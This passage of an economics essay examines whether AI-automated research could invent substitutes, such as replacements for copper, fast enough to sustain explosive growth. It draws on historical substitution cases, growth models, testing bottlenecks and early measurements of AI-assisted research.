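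The change was also very slow. Londoners were heating their homes with coal by the late sixteenth century, after building chimneys to suit it, so for them coal was a known substitute. Iron makers could not do the same, because impurities in coal spoiled the metal. People were patenting ways to smelt iron with coal in the 1620s, and Abraham Darby smelted iron successfully with coke in 1709. Coke did not replace charcoal in most British ironmaking until the 1770s or 1780s.

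### Searches that took longer or failed

These cases are all famous because they succeeded, so the delays in the table are shorter than those of searches in general. An average of completion times leaves out any attempt that hasn't succeeded, even one that has run for 70 years.

Titanium, for example, is strong, light and resistant to rust, and its ores are plentiful, but it binds to oxygen so tightly that the metal is expensive to extract. William Kroll developed a method in the 1930s, and commercial production began in 1948. Workers react titanium chloride with molten magnesium in a sealed vessel for days, let it cool, and break out a spongy lump of metal. Kroll expected electrolysis, the method used for aluminium, to replace his own within about 15 years, but his is still in use.

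Companies and governments have looked for a cheaper process ever since. Several built electrolytic pilot plants between the 1950s and the 1980s and then gave up. During electrolysis, titanium ions switch between charge states, which wastes current, and the metal tends to form fragile crystals that trap salt. In the late 1990s, researchers at Cambridge found they could remove oxygen directly from solid titanium oxide in molten salt. Many metallurgists expected this to transform the industry, but the company founded to develop it went into administration in 2019. A few companies now make titanium powder by newer methods, but nearly all new titanium metal still starts with Kroll's process.

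Other searches failed because of the raw material or the price. After his success with ammonia, Haber spent several years trying to extract gold from seawater to pay Germany's war debts, and gave up when he found far less gold there than earlier measurements had suggested. During the rubber shortage, the US government planted thousands of hectares of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but got less than 2,000 tonnes from it. In 1982 Exxon abandoned a large project to make oil from shale rock in Colorado, as its costs rose and the price of oil fell.

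An opposite bias also exists, because people soon forget a shortage that a known substitute relieved. In 1978 rebels invaded the mining region of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the price of cobalt rose several times over. Many manufacturers replaced their cobalt magnets with ferrite ones within a few years, and the episode now receives little attention.

The cobalt shortage also made the search for strong cobalt-free magnets more urgent. In 1983 General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo independently announced magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, and factories were making them by about 1986. This is one of the fastest recorded inventions in response to a shortage, and it led to the rare-earth magnets that robots now need.

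### How far output would grow during the search

The table groups the cases by how new the technology was. The years are counted from the shortage or warning, so they include any time when nobody was trying very hard to find a solution.

| Technology | Novelty | Years to first commercial plant | Years to a large share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian cotton in British mills | Known substitute | None needed | 1 |
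| Synthetic rubber in the US | Known substitute | Under 1 | 2 |
| Rare earths from outside China | Mostly copies | 2–3 | 4 |
| Taconite iron ore | Scale-up | About 40 (13 from the wartime shortage) | About 55 (28 from the wartime shortage) |
| Neodymium magnets | Invention | About 8 | Roughly 12 |
| Froth flotation | Invention | About 10 for zinc, 20 for copper | About 30 |
| Synthetic ammonia | Invention | 15 | About 32 |
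| Cheaper titanium metal | Invention | Over 70, with no replacement yet at large scale | – |

In these cases, known substitutes and copies supplied a large share within about four years, while successful inventions took 10 to 30 years. The sample is small and not random, but the gap is wide, and it fits Popp's finding that industries responded to high energy prices mostly by using technology they already had.

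In Binder's transition estimate, output takes 4.3 years to double the first time and about 2.3 years for each later doubling. If a search began when the expansion did and took as long as the one for neodymium magnets, the first plant would open when the economy was about six times its present size, or about 50 times if the search took as long as the one for synthetic ammonia. Even with aluminium replacing three-quarters of the copper in new products, copper deposits would run out after about 13 years. If a substitute for the remaining copper took as long as ammonia, its first plant would open two years after the deposits ran out, and supplying the whole economy would take many more years.

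Companies could avoid some of the delay by starting before prices rose, as the ammonia chemists did, but they often don't because starting early is risky. The first taconite plant closed because the ore it was meant to replace was still cheap, and another 31 years passed before a large plant succeeded.

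## Whether faster invention by AI removes the distinction

Some defenders of the fast-growth view reply that AI would do the work of inventors as well as factory workers. If AI had new designs ready by the time inputs for the old ones ran short, growth would not have to slow.

Anyone who makes this reply drops the claim that known designs are enough. Nearly every new factory would still be a copy of another, since builders can repeat a process thousands of times once engineers have invented it. But the supply of new designs would determine how fast industry grew, as the critics say. The two sides would then disagree only about how quickly AI could invent.

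### How much faster invention would have to be

Suppose the economy needs a process that would take 15 years to develop at today's pace, about as long as synthetic ammonia took to reach its first plant. If output doubles every year, it grows tenfold in 3.3 years and a hundredfold in 6.6. Development would have to be 4.5 times as fast as today for the process to be ready by the time output has grown tenfold, or 2.3 times as fast for it to be ready by the time output has grown a hundredfold.

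A slower start relaxes this a good deal. The last two columns of the table use Binder's transition estimate, in which the first doubling takes 4.3 years and each later doubling takes 2.3 years.

| Development time at today's pace | Speed-up needed by 10 times, yearly doubling | By 100 times, yearly doubling | By 10 times, slower start | By 100 times, slower start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | None |
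| 30 years | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

AI might also start work on the process before the expansion begins. Forethought expects AI to automate thinking before physical work, because thinking tasks leave more data to learn from. With a five-year head start, the speed-up needed to finish by the time output has grown tenfold would fall from 4.5 times to 1.8 times, even if output doubled every year. But companies often won't pay to replace a material that is still cheap.

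A late invention would delay growth without ending it. If most new wiring used aluminium, copper deposits would last almost five doublings. If AI developed another substitute in 7.5 years instead of 15, an economy that had doubled every year would wait less than three years for the first plant.

### Automating production and automating research

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' models of what happens when machines take over production, research or both. In most of these models, automating production is enough for fast growth. Output approaches A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth is rapid even if A never changes (premise 3), and it accelerates if research keeps raising A.

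Automating only research does less. In the standard model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

L^λ × A^(−β)

where L is research effort and A is now the level of technology. A larger λ means that adding researchers helps more, and a larger β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly as technology advances. In the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort.

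If people still had to make everything, the supply of machines for research would grow only as fast as the rest of the economy. With λ/β at about 1/3, that loop is too weak to sustain growth without a rising population. A temporary burst would still be possible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

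The reply therefore works best if machines do both production and research, but the result also depends on natural resources. If other inputs can always replace a resource that earns 5 per cent of income, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when people do the work. Progress of 1 per cent a year would support growth of 20 per cent. If nothing can fully replace the resource, output can eventually grow only as fast as inventors find ways to use less of it, even if both jobs are automated.

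Trammell and Korinek think that limit is far away, because natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income and sunlight and low-grade metals are plentiful. But a cheap resource can still cause delays, and they note that other inputs replace energy much less easily over short periods than over long ones. An economy that doubled every year would have little time to adjust.

### Ideas that are harder to find

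In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that invention requires more and more research effort. They calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The ratio of 1/3 is their estimate for the whole US economy, and it means that research effort has to double three times for technology to double once.

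But AI could make research effort double very quickly. Cunningham's unfinished draft *Taking AGI Literally* points out that Bloom and colleagues found a low ratio of technological progress to research growth, not a falling one. If research effort grew by 100 per cent a year instead of 5, technology would eventually improve 20 times as fast. With a ratio of 1/3, technology would then double every three years.

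The first few doublings of output might be over before research reached that pace. The same model can show how much progress would fit into them. Suppose technology now improves by 2 per cent a year and research effort starts doubling every year. Once research effort is X times its starting level, total progress is

ln(A/A₀) = (1/β) × ln(1 + (X^λ − 1) × g₀/g*)

where A₀ is the starting level of technology, g₀ is its starting growth rate and g* is the rate it eventually reaches, 0.231 a year. Dividing the result by 0.02 converts it into years of progress at today's pace. Bloom and colleagues could estimate λ/β but not λ itself, so the table tries two values.

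| Research effort | λ | Years of progress by 10 times output | By 100 times output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the economy | 0.5 | 6 | 19 |
| Grows with the economy | 1 | 10 | 38 |
| Jumps tenfold, then grows with the economy | 0.5 | 15 | 41 |
| Jumps tenfold, then grows with the economy | 1 | 36 | 74 |

If research only kept pace with the economy, a 15-year invention would not be ready by the time the economy had grown tenfold, but it would be ready well before the economy had grown a hundredfold. If AI first multiplied research effort by ten, the invention would be ready by both points. So the finding that ideas are getting harder to find does not refute the rejoinder if AI adds enough researchers early on.

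These figures are averages for all technology, and the model has no minimum time for an experiment. Trammell and Korinek also describe models in which progress has a maximum speed, no matter how many researchers work on it, perhaps because each experiment depends on the one before. In those models, automation would bring the economy to the maximum speed sooner but could not raise it.

### Learning rates for robots

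Forethought forecasts that the growth rate of robots would double after their number had doubled one to five times. This assumes that robots would become cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. Forethought had no trustworthy data for robots, so it used learning rates from other industries. Costs halved after output doubled one to ten times in chemicals, two to ten times in energy and one to 2.5 times in computer hardware. The investment firm ARK Invest puts the figure for robots at one doubling but does not publish its data.

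Forethought also lists three doublings for the economy as a whole, citing Bloom and colleagues. This is the inverse of the 1/3 ratio, so it refers to doublings of research effort, not of output. We can apply it to robots only if research grows as fast as robot production.

Learning of this kind would make the timing problem worse. Suppose output at first doubles in a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Output then grows a hundredfold in 4.7 years, instead of 6.6 years with a constant doubling time. To arrive within that period, an invention that would otherwise take 15 years has to be developed 3.2 times as fast, instead of 2.3 times. Cheaper robots would bring the copper shortage forward, because they speed up growth without making copper more plentiful.

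Cheaper robots alone would not double the growth rate either. In Binder's calculation, robots are a small part of what a growing economy has to build, so factories, machine tools and power plants would have to become cheaper too. Forethought acknowledges that one kind of equipment with a poor learning rate could hold back the rest.

### The slowest task

In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much AI could speed up research if it could do only part of the work. Clancy uses a model in which every invention requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If AI takes over half the tasks and the people who used to do them help with the other half, progress becomes twice as fast but no faster, even if AI finishes its half instantly.

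Clancy thinks a century of automation did not make growth accelerate because the remaining tasks kept needing more work. If machines take over 1 per cent of research tasks each year, but the remaining tasks also need 1 per cent more work, the two effects cancel out. In this model, growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or covers every task. Besiroglu replies that partial automation could still achieve a lot. With three-quarters of tasks automated, he estimates that ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling all human labour, and chip makers could supply that many.

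Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". Suppose machines could do a group of tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks account for a share s of costs. Output would then be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. With σ at 0.5, perfect automation of software, about 2 per cent of the US economy, raises output by 2 per cent. Perfect automation of all thinking work, about a third of the economy, raises it by 50 per cent.

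In their main simulation, accelerating automation leaves output only 4 per cent above its previous trend by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. They call the results very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past.

Their weak links are jobs that only people can do, and an industrial explosion begins when no such jobs are left. In their own model, growth explodes once machines can do everything. Cunningham likewise argues that forecasts of this kind predict modest growth because they assume full automation is decades away. The 4 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to an economy that is already fully automated.

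But the formula applies to anything that stays slow, including physical tests. If thinking is half the cost of developing an industrial process and becomes free, the output of research doubles when σ is 0.5 and rises by 26 per cent when σ is 0.25. With σ at 0.5, research would become 4.5 times as productive only if thinking made up 78 per cent of the cost. A richer economy could pay for more tests, though extra money does not always make a test finish sooner.

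### Design time and testing time

Developing an industrial process mixes work that more AI could speed up with work that takes physical time.

| Step | How AI could speed it up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and analysis | More and faster thinking, better simulation | Gathering missing data |
| Laboratory trials | Robots running many trials at once | The length of each trial |
| Pilot plant | Faster planning and round-the-clock building | Construction, then months of operation |
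| Wear tests | Harsher tests that speed up ageing | Checking that harsh tests match normal use |
| First full-size plant | Fewer planning mistakes | Construction and start-up |

Suppose a 15-year development consists of six years of thinking, planning and negotiation and nine years of physical work. If AI made the first part instant, the project would still take nine years, only 1.7 times as fast as before. If output doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in about 3.3 years, and the physical work would also have to go 2.7 times as fast for the project to be ready by then. With Binder's slower start, nine years would be just short enough for the project to be ready by the time output had grown tenfold.

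Physical work can go faster if engineers run tests side by side. Besiroglu suggests launching tens or hundreds of rocket designs at about the same time, instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again the next year. But testing this way requires building more. Suppose a process has one setting with 1,000 possible values, and each pilot plant takes a year to show whether its setting was too high or too low. Engineers who test one plant at a time, always trying the middle of the remaining range, need ten plants and ten years. If they build 31 plants at a time, they need 62 plants and two years. To finish in one year, they need about 1,000 plants.

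An economy several times larger than today's could afford 62 pilot plants for an important process. But building that many works only if engineers know which setting to vary. Some problems, like the hydrogen damage to BASF's ammonia reactors, may appear only once a plant is running, and engineers then have to design a fix and test again.

Wear tests are harder to speed up by running them side by side, because testing a hundred bearings for a month does not show how one bearing behaves after eight years. Engineers use heat, vibration or heavy loads to age parts faster. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions run twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature, so a part kept 40°C hotter than usual would age about 16 months in one month. But the heat may cause failures that would never happen in normal use, or not cause the ones that would. This is one reason nobody can be sure how long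 a new perovskite panel will last outdoors.

Fast growth also makes long wear tests less necessary, because a machine that only has to last two years does not need a ten-year test. The danger is a fault that nobody notices in time. If every new machine used a design that failed after two years, three-quarters of all machines would have that design by the time the first ones broke.

Clancy considers many of these proposals speculative. Nobody knows how much AI would improve the design of experiments, or how far simulation can replace them. He also expects some waits to be unavoidable, such as for crops to grow or a disease to progress. Most industrial tests don't depend on living things, so AI may be able to speed them up more than it can farming or medicine.

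Forethought adds that some research may not accelerate until the industrial explosion has begun, because it needs laboratories and test plants that don't exist yet. The expansion could provide them, but the first new designs might then arrive later than one would expect from the number of virtual researchers.

### Evidence from AI research

The clearest recent measurements of AI's effect on research come from AI companies, where AI already helps to develop its successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, it is if

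return to research × response of research to AI × response of AI to better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On that scale the last term is about 6.5, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

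The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, which is a little under 60 per cent of the increase the model requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

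They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining later. Two of them published a note through METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, saying they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The two list several things that might stop it, such as shortages of data or computing, but do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

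This reply does not depend on self-sustaining acceleration. A single fourfold speedup would cut a 15-year invention to just under four years. That is almost soon enough to arrive by the time output has grown tenfold, even if output doubles every year. But the engineers' fourfold estimate was of their own productivity in software work, not of the time from an idea to a working smelter.

AI working alone has achieved less. The Decoder reports a METR study of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

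This was a demanding test because the starting point was already highly optimised. But the result fits the observation behind *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) that AI agents contribute to advanced research but have so far made only the easy improvements. If they soon run out of these, early gains will overstate how much they can speed up a long project.

### From software to smelters

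Software is an unusually favourable field for automated research. At 16 hours for each 1 per cent, the whole 33-fold improvement would amount to about 5,600 hours of work, or roughly three years for one person. Progress can be this fast because a trial takes minutes, costs little and gives a clear score, whereas a failed trial of a new smelting process might take a year and ruin the furnace.

Mathematics is similar, because a computer can check a formal proof without building anything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think progress is more likely to accelerate first in software, games and mathematics, where AI can easily check its answers, while messier fields advance slowly. Computational chemistry might benefit early and lead to new materials, but a material that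 a computer predicts will be stable may still be expensive to make in a factory.

Research also seems to yield more progress in computing than elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek put λ/β, the return to research, at about 5 for computer chips, more than 1 for software and 1/3 for the whole economy. The chip figure may be too high, because chip makers also benefited from research in other industries. Even so, forecasting that mines and power plants will improve as fast as computing means assuming that their technology will be far easier to improve than it has been so far.

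Automated laboratories provide more relevant evidence. At the University of Liverpool, Benjamin Burger and colleagues (2020) used a mobile robot to search for a better catalyst for making hydrogen with light. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture about six times as active as the one it started with. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misread the measurements.

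The Liverpool robot shows that machines can greatly speed up a search when each trial is small and easy to measure. The dispute over the Berkeley results shows that checking a result can be harder than producing it. Both laboratories worked with small samples, so they did not have to solve the problems of scale-up, such as keeping a large reactor running for a year.

### Several inventions at once

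Besiroglu proposes a test for claims that a scarce resource would stop growth. The resource must be vital, very hard to replace even with advanced technology, and impossible to supply in roughly ten times the current quantity. Copper nearly meets these conditions if industry keeps using it as it does now, though using aluminium instead can postpone the shortage. After that, the argument depends on what counts as advanced technology and whether it arrives in time.

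Clancy's main concern is that many moderate obstacles could add up. A much larger economy might need a new battery, a new source of copper and several other inventions within a few years of each other. If it needed six, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready in time, the chance that all six would be ready would be only 26 per cent.

AI could improve those odds by trying more than one approach to each problem. With two independent approaches, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of solving any one problem rises to 96 per cent, and the chance of solving all six rises to 78 per cent. But the approaches may not be independent. For example, two battery designs that each need a year of testing will both be late if the economy needs batteries sooner.
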